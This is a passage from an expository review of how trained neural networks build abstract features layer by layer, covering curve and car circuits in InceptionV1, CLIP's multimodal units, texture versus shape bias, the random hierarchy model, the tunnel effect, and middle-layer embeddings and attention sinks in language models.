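Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured a similar progression without naming any units. They estimated the mutual information between single units of VGG-16, this time trained on ImageNet, and properties of the image. Information about brightness fell from the first layer onwards. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and information about edges and corners in the fifth. Information about the category stayed low for half the network's depth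 and rose sharply only near the end. They also kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later ones random. Contrast information then kept rising through the random convolutional layers, so its fall in the fully trained network resulted from training. These measurements cover only single units, so the layer as a whole may still contain information that its individual units no longer encode.

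### From curves to a car

Overlap scores show that object features appear in deeper layers than texture features, but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Olah and colleagues studied this by examining the weights of InceptionV1, another classifier trained on ImageNet. Each connection between two of its units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Where a weight is positive, activity in the earlier unit raises the activation of the later one.

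The simplest case is a family of units that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. The weights to each unit from an earlier, cruder curve detector at the same angle are positive along a curve and near zero or slightly negative elsewhere. The later unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. Pieces at the opposite angle lower its activation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) tested this explanation by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. The hand-set curve detectors approximated the responses of the learned ones across a range of angles and radii, which is strong evidence that the explanation covers most of what these units compute.

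The same kind of reading explains a car detector deeper in the network. Units in the preceding layers respond to car windows and to wheels. The car detector has positive weights for windows towards the top of its field of view and for wheels towards the bottom. It therefore combines features with recognisable meanings and depends on how they are arranged. The car has its own unit in this layer, but in the next layer the network spreads the feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. A later section explains this arrangement.

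Composition can also produce invariance. InceptionV1 has separate series of units for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. The weights show that the two series suppress each other over three layers, and then a further unit combines them and responds to heads facing either way. The network could have achieved something similar more crudely by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, without first distinguishing the two directions.

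Olah and colleagues chose these cases because they were clear, and most come from one network. They described their evidence that other networks learn the same features as anecdotal, although they also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet.

### Photographs, drawings and names

In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports comparable units in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. A unit in CLIP's second-to-last layer responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider". For comparison, the paper describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but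 not significantly to drawings of them.

The Spider-Man unit also responds to real spiders, so it does not represent only one character. Its inputs share an association that is common in internet captions. Units in CLIP can be invariant to surface details and still group inputs by false or harmful associations. According to OpenAI, one unit for the Middle East was associated with terrorism, and another responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas.

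Abstraction can also make a model easier to fool. A finance-related unit in CLIP responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", so writing those characters over a photograph of a dog could make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI also searched for a unit that represents San Francisco and found none, although the model can often recognise photographs taken there, so some abstract information has no unit of its own even in a model with very abstract units.

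### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, challenged the idea that networks recognise objects by their shape, which the account of edges, parts and objects implies. They made 1,280 images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The objects and textures came from 16 categories, and they used only originals that four well-known networks classified correctly. People and networks had to assign each image to one category.

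When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape in 95.9 per cent of cases. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, which were a substantial share for both people and networks.

ImageNet may not require a network to learn whole shapes. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of images. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the images' textures with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, a network with the same limit reached only 10 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these repainted images classified by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time, so the preference for texture is not fixed by the architecture.

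They argued that shape-based features are also more useful for other tasks. Training a network on both repainted and ordinary images, and then further on ordinary ones, raised a standard score for locating objects in another dataset from 70.7 to 75.1. But the network trained only on repainted images scored 70.6, no better than the standard one, despite its strong preference for shape. The improvement seems to come from the mixture of images at least as much as from the preference for shape.

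*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticised the design of the original test. The texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline, and the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the picture. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. More fundamentally, a network might prefer texture when the two conflict and still depend on shape in ordinary photographs.

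They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape too. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail while mostly preserving edges. Twenty people classified the same 800 images as the networks. An older-style ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when overall shape was disrupted and 80 per cent when texture was smoothed. When local shape was disrupted, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

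This supports their claim that standard networks depend heavily on local shape, but it doesn't support a direct comparison of shape with texture. In their checks, a nearly identical filter left about half of the measured texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the measured shape. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy further. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both saw the same altered images.

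The two studies agree, despite their titles, that older networks could recognise objects without using the overall arrangement of their parts, which people rely on when shape and texture conflict. This fits with detectors for textures and parts, but it casts doubt on the last step of the standard account, in which the network recognises an object by assembling its parts into a whole. Still, the car detector in InceptionV1 shows that a network can learn such an arrangement. Burgert and colleagues also review work in which deeper layers encoded shape, although the classification did not consistently use it.

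Newer models depend less on local shape. With a modern training procedure, a ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional design, kept 65 per cent. Several other convolutional networks still depended much more on local shape. Of the models tested, those trained on images paired with text, as CLIP was, came closest to human behaviour. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

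### Vision transformers

In a convolutional network, part of this progression results from the architecture, because a unit in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image and cannot detect a whole dog that fills the picture. Vision transformers don't have this limit. They split the image into patches, which they treat as tokens, and attention can combine information from the entire image in the first layer.

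Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, tested whether the order holds in four vision transformers. The models shared a 12-layer design but were trained differently: one on labels, one on captions (CLIP), one by filling in missing parts of images (MAE) and one by another method without labels (DINOv2). For each of the 768 units in each layer, the researchers found the images that activated it most and used a separate CLIP model to choose the best-matching word from a list of 20,000. They kept only the units whose match was better than the layer's average.

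Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different concepts per layer roughly doubled with depth, partly because several units in an early layer often match the same concept. For example, 19 units in the first layer of the model trained on labels matched the word "green".

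The coarse order from colours and textures to objects therefore does not depend on small fields of view. The evidence is weaker for the finer steps, because the categories in this test did not include edges or object parts, and a method that names units with words is poorly suited to features like curves at a certain angle. The models, first released between 2020 and 2023, are also no longer the newest.

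Researchers have studied those finer steps in convolutional networks, where the stages overlap. According to an overview by Olah and colleagues, quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the first five layers of InceptionV1 already contain detectors for eyes and crude detectors for very small heads, alongside detectors for curves and circles. Detecting an eye that covers a few pixels takes no more layers than detecting a curve of the same size.

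The order also depends on what the network produces. Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens from a list of random numbers. Units that matched objects and parts were most varied in the fifth of its 15 convolutional layers. The last layers of an image generator have to produce colours and edges, so the most abstract features are in intermediate layers.

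## Why training builds abstract features before the last layer

Hinton had no general theory of why his network came to represent generation and family branch. Later work suggests an explanation with four premises:

1. Natural data have levels, in which larger parts consist of smaller ones.
2. Different parts can play the same role, so a network that treats them alike needs fewer examples.
3. Gradient descent finds these groups of parts because their members correlate with the target in the same way.
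4. The last layers serve the output and drop what it does not need, so the features most useful for other tasks lie earlier.

Suppose a face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each comes in ten varieties, which gives 1,000 combinations. A network that learned each combination separately would need examples of all 1,000, but a network that first detects the eyes, nose and mouth separately has only 30 varieties to learn.

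Real data must have some structure that networks exploit. In d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 for the effective dimension of ImageNet. At that dimension, halving the distance would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many photographs. Networks learn to classify ImageNet from little more than a million, so they can't depend on having seen a close match for every new image. But this argument does not show that the structure consists of levels.

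### The random hierarchy model

Nobody knows the exact structure of photographs, so Cagnetta and colleagues created synthetic data whose structure they could control. Their random hierarchy model generates each string of symbols by replacing a class label with s high-level symbols, much as a picture might consist of a face, a body and a background. It then replaces each of these with s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The network must predict the class from the lowest-level symbols alone.

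Every label and every symbol has m possible replacement strings, and the program picks one at random. These strings are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. The researchers draw the list of replacements at random for each task and then keep it fixed. Each string can replace only one symbol, which prevents ambiguity.

Consider 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, 8 replacements for each symbol, a branching of 2 and 3 levels. The label turns into two symbols, then four, then eight. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with eight options each, so each class has 8⁷ possible inputs, and the eight classes together have 8⁸, or about 16.8 million. In general, with n_c classes and inputs of length d = s^L, the number of possible inputs is

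P_max = n_c m^((d − 1)/(s − 1))

Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers learned such tasks from about

P* = n_c m^L

examples. In this case that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing, which here means below about 9 per cent. Fully connected networks with enough layers gave similar results. A fourth level would double the input to 16 symbols and raise the number of possible inputs to 281 trillion, but by the same formula a deep network would need only 32,768 examples.

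This reduction in the number of examples required depth. On tasks with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

A deep network might in principle succeed without grouping synonyms. To find out, the researchers replaced pairs of symbols in an input x with synonyms, which gives a new input x′, and measured how far this moved the activations f_k of layer k. They divided the result by the typical distance between the activations for two unrelated inputs, x and y:

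S = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩

The angle brackets stand for averages over many inputs. A value near 1 means the layer responds to synonyms as if they were unrelated, and 0 means it does not distinguish them.

The second layer became less sensitive to the lowest-level synonyms at the same training set size at which the network learned the task. When Cagnetta and colleagues divided the training set size by n_c m^L, the curves for tasks of different sizes coincided. In the case with 8 classes, layers from the second onward ignored the choice between lowest-level synonyms. Layers from the third onward also ignored the choice at the next level, and layers from the fourth onward ignored it at the top level too. This invariance, which defines an abstract feature, increases with depth. The researchers know which inputs are equivalent in this task, whereas with photographs people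 have to guess what a unit detects.

### Finding synonyms by counting

The formula n_c m^L follows from how often each pair of symbols occurs in each class. Suppose "ab" and "dc" are two replacements for the same symbol. The program picks between them without regard to the label, so within each class, both occur equally often. Pairs that replace different symbols usually differ in how often they occur in each class, because the rules are random. A learner can therefore identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each label.

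With 8 classes, the program makes three choices in a row to produce the first pair of the input, so each class has 8³ = 512 possible sequences of choices. There are 64 possible pairs, so about 8 sequences lead to each. Because the rules are random, this number varies between pairs by about √8, or 35 per cent of the average, and this variation is the signal that distinguishes the pairs. In P training examples, a given pair occurs in first position with a given label about P/512 times, with a sampling error of about √(P/512). This error is also 35 per cent of the average count when P/512 = 8, or P = 4,096. With far fewer examples, sampling error hides the real differences between pairs.

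Gradient descent can do this counting in a single step. Cagnetta and colleagues derived how the first step changes the response of a hidden unit h to a pair μ in a small network that receives only that pair:

Δf_h(μ) = Σ_α a_hα [N(μ, α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c P)]

Here N(μ, α) is the number of training examples with pair μ and label α, N(μ) is the number with pair μ and any label, and a_hα is the unit's output weight for label α. Synonyms have the same counts apart from sampling error, so the unit's response to them changes by the same amount.

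This derivation covers one layer and one step. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) gives a proof for the whole hierarchy by showing that training works for each layer and chaining these results.

The researchers also made counting useless by choosing rules under which every pair occurred equally often in every class, while keeping the levels and the synonyms. Convolutional networks with the same number of layers then did little better than guessing, especially when there were more than two symbols, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. A network can therefore learn from a hierarchy only if the parts correlate with the target.

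Cagnetta and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much data a real task requires. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which gave a range of about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them, so the agreement is weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

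### Sentences and real text

In the original model, every input has a tree of the same shape, so the network never has to work out which symbols belong together. Sentences are harder to group. In "the complex houses", "houses" may be a noun or a verb, and the grouping depends on which it is. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) allowed a symbol to be replaced by either two or three symbols, which makes the trees vary in shape and some strings ambiguous.

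They devised an algorithm that learns the rules from labelled sentences. It finds pairs and triples that correlate with the label, groups those with similar correlations, replaces each group with a new symbol and repeats the process one level up. They used the algorithm to predict how the number of examples needed should grow with the number of symbols v. It should grow as v² when there are few rules, and as v⁵ when the grammar has three levels and uses a quarter of all possible pairs and triples. Convolutional networks matched both predictions. Parley and colleagues tested transformers only on the first prediction, and the transformers matched it. The agreement suggests that the networks use the same correlations as the algorithm, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent goes through the same steps. Also, all branches in these grammars have the same depth, unlike those in real sentences.

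Language models are trained to predict tokens, without labels. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) explains how a model can still learn one level after another. Once it has reconstructed the low-level symbols, it can use them as a coarse description of the context, and correlations between this description and individual tokens reveal the next level.

Architecture affects how efficiently training builds abstract features. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compared transformers with convolutional networks on artificial languages. The convolutional networks can do better on these languages because they apply the same weights at every position.

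In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tested the role of correlations on real text, without assuming any grammar. In their measurements, the correlation between two tokens falls roughly as n^(−β) with the distance n between them. When a model uses the n preceding tokens, the gap between its uncertainty about the next token and the minimum uncertainty shrinks roughly as n^(−γ). Sampling noise shrinks as 1/√P with the number of training tokens P, so a larger dataset makes weaker and more distant correlations detectable. The usable context should therefore grow as P^(1/(2β)), and the part of the loss that more data can remove should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

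For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325 give an exponent of 0.185, so doubling the data should remove about 12 per cent of the avoidable loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141, so doubling the data should remove about 9 per cent. Results from small transformers trained from scratch matched both predictions.

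Even the largest training sets in these experiments let models use only a few tens of tokens of context, so it is an open question whether the theory holds for the largest current models. The experiments support the idea that a model learns a dependency when the dependency's correlations rise above the noise. They are not evidence that the model represents synonyms alike, because they measured the loss and did not examine the hidden layers.

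### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The strength of a correlation also affects when a network learns it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a linear network with one hidden layer, ŷ = W₂W₁x. The input x identifies an item and the output ŷ lists its properties. Their example uses four living things, and this table adapts it:

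| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, which latent semantic analysis applies to words and documents, gives four components here. The strongest, with strength √7 ≈ 2.65, represents what all four items have in common. The second, with strength √3 ≈ 1.73, contrasts animals with plants. The other two, each with strength 1, contrast the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose.

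Let s be the strength of a component in the data and a the strength that the network has learned so far. Starting from small random weights, a changes during training according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. The factor a is there because the gradient for each table of weights is multiplied by the other table, which at first is close to zero. Each component therefore grows very slowly, then rises sharply and levels off, and stronger components rise sooner. Learning one from a small starting value ε takes a time of about

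t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.001, the network learns the common component after about 3.0 units of time, the difference between animals and plants after 4.3, and the two finer differences after 6.9. A network with no hidden layer instead follows τ da/dt = s − a and takes between 6.9 and 7.9 units to learn each component, so it learns broad and fine distinctions at nearly the same time.

Saxe and colleagues found the same order for data generated by a branching tree, because the broader distinctions in such data are always the stronger components. Word2vec also learns its components in order of strength, as a later section explains.

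This order causes temporary errors. After the network has separated animals from plants, but before it has separated birds from fish, it gives the canary and the salmon the same properties. With the values in the table, its "flies" output for the salmon is then 0.5, although no training example pairs salmon with flying. The output returns to zero once the network learns to separate birds from fish. Networks without a hidden layer never make this kind of error.

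This network learns the broad distinctions earlier in training, not in an earlier layer, since it has only one hidden layer. The analysis therefore helps explain why gradient descent finds groups that share many properties, but not why different levels of abstraction appear at different depths.

### Data without levels, shortcuts and wide networks

Some data have no hierarchy, and networks can still learn abstract categories from them. Saxe and colleagues made a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties in which three unrelated categories were hidden in noise. Their network learned three clusters. Whether it can find a category depends on a single quantity, which they call coherence:

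C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

The category has K_o of the N_o items and K_f of the N_f properties. Its properties occur in its items with probability p, and every other pairing of an item and a property occurs with probability q. The network finds the category only if its coherence C is above 1. When the fraction in square brackets equals 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties in this dataset has a coherence of about 1.26, which is high enough for the network to find it. Abstract features therefore don't require levels in general. Levels matter for the narrower claim that a deep network can learn from far fewer examples than a shallow one by building features in stages.

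Shortcuts are a more serious problem for the argument. Gradient descent groups inputs by how they correlate with the target, whether or not people would recognise the group. The network described earlier that could use only small patches still did fairly well on ImageNet, although it could not assemble a whole object. The random hierarchy model cannot show how common such shortcuts are, because its labels depend on every symbol in the input. For real images, the argument implies that training produces features that help with the training task. These features will match the parts people name only as far as those parts help with the task, and many classifiers' bias toward texture suggests that the match is often imperfect.

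Very wide networks can also fit their training data without building abstract features. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, each hidden weight changes less during training as the layer gets wider. In the extreme case, known as the lazy regime, the hidden features stay almost as they were at the random start. Cagnetta and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by making the output weights smaller by a further factor of √H, where H is the width of the layer, which keeps the hidden features changing however wide the network is. When they trained deep networks in the lazy regime, the number of examples needed again grew exponentially with the length of the input, even if the architecture matched the task's hierarchy.

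### Reusing layers for another task

Which layers hold the most useful abstract features depends on what the last layers have to produce. In the generator of kitchen pictures described earlier, the last layers produce colours and edges. In a language model, they have to produce a particular token, and the next section describes how this affects the late layers. In a classifier, they produce a label, and anything that does not help to choose the label can disappear.

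In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how useful each layer is for a new task. They split ImageNet at random into two halves of 500 categories each and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other half. As a control, they repeated this with layers copied from a network trained on the half being classified.

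Yosinski and colleagues found that the first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. It also fell in the control when they froze the first three to six layers, most with four or five. These layers had adapted to each other during training, and new layers trained on top of frozen ones could not recover the same solution. The researchers attribute most of the loss at layers three to five to this effect, and most of the loss at layers six and seven to features specific to the original categories.

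The loss also depended on how similar the two tasks were. With seven copied layers, accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower than for a network trained entirely on the new task when the halves were random, and 25 points lower when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Even then, copied layers worked better than random ones. With three or more frozen random layers, accuracy was close to chance, perhaps partly because the training settings did not suit such a network.

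When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning, the network outperformed one trained only on the new task, by 1.6 per cent on average and by 2.1 per cent when they copied at least five layers. Continuing to train a network on its original half for equally long did not bring the same improvement. The deeper layers therefore contained something useful for the other categories, although they were too specialised to work well unchanged.

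By this measure, the most reusable layers are the first two, whose features are edges, colours and simple combinations of them. But the layers above the copied ones were retrained on about 645,000 images, so an early layer can do well in this test because it has discarded little information, even if a new task still requires a lot of processing. A linear probe adds only a weighted sum of a layer's features, so researchers can use it to find the layer by which most of that processing is complete.

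### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained linear probes on every layer of several image classifiers. They looked for the first layer at which a probe reached 95 or 98 per cent of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Layers | Training data | Layer for 95 per cent | Layer for 98 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
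| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In VGG-19, the first seven or eight layers made the classes almost fully separable by a linear classifier, and the remaining eleven or twelve added very little accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues call these later layers the tunnel. On CIFAR-10, the rank of the representations (counting only directions with variance above a small threshold) fell in the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. The vectors of each class also moved closer to their average, while the averages of different classes moved further apart.

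The tunnel contributes to the network's accuracy, which dropped considerably when the researchers reset the tunnel's weights to their starting values. But it also makes the representations less useful for other tasks. The researchers trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes from the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most experiments, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined along with the rank.

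The number of layers a network needs before the tunnel depends on the task. In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so extra layers only made it longer. The tunnel was shorter for tasks with more classes, and in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 it took up only the last few layers. The long tunnels in the table therefore come from networks with many more layers than their task required, and the same networks might have no tunnel on a harder task.

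Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* that each layer of a deep linear network reduces the spread within classes by roughly the same factor and increases the separation between classes by roughly the same amount. If each layer left a tenth of the spread, for example, three layers would leave a thousandth.

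The proof requires nearly perpendicular inputs, more dimensions than training examples, and weights that satisfy several conditions, including being close to low rank. A linear network also can't make classes linearly separable, as the early layers of a classifier do, so it is a better model of the layers after that point. In experiments, nonlinear networks followed the pattern approximately. When Wang and colleagues trained linear networks from the default starting weights of a standard software library, the spread within classes still shrank at a steady rate, but the separation between classes no longer grew regularly. The contraction within classes is therefore better supported than the growth in separation.

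They also tested whether being close to the output makes a layer less reusable. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with one to five extra layers inserted before the final classifier. After training, they removed the extra layers and used a linear probe to test the remaining network on CIFAR-10. The more extra layers there had been during training, the less the remaining network's classes had contracted and the more accurate the probe was. The remaining network had the same design every time, so the difference came from its distance to the output during training.

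## The middle layers of language models

The first layers of a language model mostly represent the input words, and the last layers mostly represent the likely next word. In "The smallest puppy of the litter chewed litter in the park", the model has to turn the embedding of the last "the", which is the same in every sentence, into a vector that favours "park" or another likely word. In between, it needs more general information, such as that the text is about a young dog and that a place should come next.

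This is a reason to expect the most abstract features in the middle layers. It also suggests that these layers might be compressed, because the model can drop details of the input words there and has not yet computed the details of the output. A stronger claim is that the middle layers are both the most compressed and the most meaningful. But researchers have used "compressed" for different quantities, and they disagree about which layers make meaning easiest to read.

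There is fairly direct evidence that late layers specialise in predicting the next token. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied the final unembedding table to the vectors of every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Perplexity fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last, and in several models it improved most sharply near the end. Linear probes on a set of multiple-choice science questions, however, were most accurate between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the network, then declined. The logit lens may underrate early layers, whose vectors could encode a prediction in a form that the final table does not fit, but this would not explain why the probes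 get worse towards the end.

### Scores and entropy by layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models as a source of sentence embeddings. They tested Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token from the preceding ones, and BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They also tested Mamba, which replaces attention with a state that it updates at each token, and versions of Llama 3 that others had adapted to produce embeddings.

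The tests covered 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection. Ten tasks involve classifying texts, for example by emotion, and nine involve judging how similar two sentences are. The rest involve grouping texts by subject, ranking candidate texts and recognising duplicates. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain somewhat, but chance alone would not favour the same region of the network in different architectures.

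To measure compression, Skean and colleagues took the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt and computed the dot product of every pair. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the resulting table, the prompt entropy is

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Each pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of several perpendicular directions. The entropy is high when the tokens spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the entropy is about 1.25 bits. Three equal eigenvalues would give 1.58 bits, and a single nonzero eigenvalue would give 0 bits. The measure is closely related to the participation ratio, but the formula does not subtract the average vector first, so one very long vector can dominate it. Low entropy, like low rank, does not imply that information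 has been lost.

In Pythia, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the final layers. The dip was deeper in larger versions of the model and grew during training. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as the model filtering out irrelevant detail, which would explain why the middle layers make good embeddings.

Their other results make this explanation doubtful. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout and Mamba's changed little with depth, yet intermediate layers outperformed the last one in these models too, so the advantage does not require a dip in entropy. Entropy did correlate with task scores across the layers of a small Pythia model, but other measures correlated more strongly, including one of how little typing errors change an embedding.

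Image models provide a better test of whether the training task matters. Skean and colleagues compared five vision transformers on ImageNet. Four of them learned from labels, from altered copies of images or by filling in missing patches, and their probe accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch from the preceding ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its entropy dipped and its probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers. This fits the idea that predicting the next item specialises the last layers, although AIM was the only image model in the comparison trained this way.

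### One very large vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the entropy dip to a single token. Many language models start every text with a special token that has no meaning of its own. Within the first few layers, its vector can become hundreds or thousands of times longer than those of the other tokens. At about the same depth, many attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, start to direct most of their attention to this token. This pattern is called an attention sink. The heads copy almost nothing from this token, so a head that attends mostly to it moves little information between the other tokens.

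The long vector lowers the entropy by itself. Let M be its squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. Let α be a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the others line up with it. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest total of squared positions that the tokens can have along any one direction, so it is at least their total along the direction of the long vector:

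λ₁ ≥ M + αR

All the eigenvalues together add up to M + R, which means that the share of the first direction is

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first has a vector of length 100 while the other 99 have vectors of length 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 99, so one direction accounts for at least 99 per cent of the total squared length. Even if all 100 vectors are perpendicular to each other, the entropy is only about 0.14 bits. Without the first token it would be 6.6 bits, the maximum for 99 tokens. Prompt entropy can therefore be very low even when the meaningful tokens are not compressed at all.

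In six models with between 410 million and 8 billion weights, the first token's vector grew longer at the same depth where the entropy fell. Changes in its length and in the entropy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 2, where the length of the first token's vector and the attention it receives both jump at around layer 2.

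An intervention provides stronger evidence. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token and left everything else in place. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 on their scale instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the long vector forms in several stages, and the researchers had to remove all of them to prevent the drop in entropy. In some models, the sinks persisted even without this drop, so long vectors are more firmly linked to low entropy than to sinks.

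They nevertheless attribute the quality of middle-layer embeddings to compression. When they repeated the 32 tasks on larger next-token predictors, scores peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the network, 10 to 20 per cent above those of the early and late layers. Entropy was also low there, but it is low over most of the network in these models, so the peak is weak evidence that low entropy improves embeddings. Their intervention could test this better by showing whether embeddings get worse without the long vector.

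### Intrinsic dimension across prompts

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface. In language models it tends to peak in the early or middle layers, where prompt entropy is low, so the two measures give almost opposite pictures of the middle layers.

The two measurements are compatible because they use different sets of points. Prompt entropy describes how the tokens of one prompt spread out. To estimate intrinsic dimension, researchers represent each prompt by a single vector and examine the surface that thousands of prompts form. If all tokens of a prompt had the same vector in some layer, every prompt would have an entropy of zero there. But if that vector could vary between prompts in 20 independent ways, the intrinsic dimension would be 20. The very long first vector increases the contrast, since it dominates the entropy but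 does not affect an estimate based on the last token of each prompt.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on proteins and images. The protein models fill in missing amino acids, and the image models, called iGPT, predict the next pixel. They averaged the token vectors in each sequence and estimated the intrinsic dimension of these averages from the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours. In the protein models, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers, and rose again at the end. In iGPT, it peaked at between 25 and 32, then fell to about 22 at 40 per cent of the depth. The two larger iGPT models had a second, lower peak near the end.

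One test for meaning is how often a vector's nearest neighbours share its label, such as the object in a picture or the evolutionary family of a protein. In these models, neighbours shared labels most often after the first peak, where the dimension had reached its minimum, so the low-dimensional layers were the most meaningful by this test.

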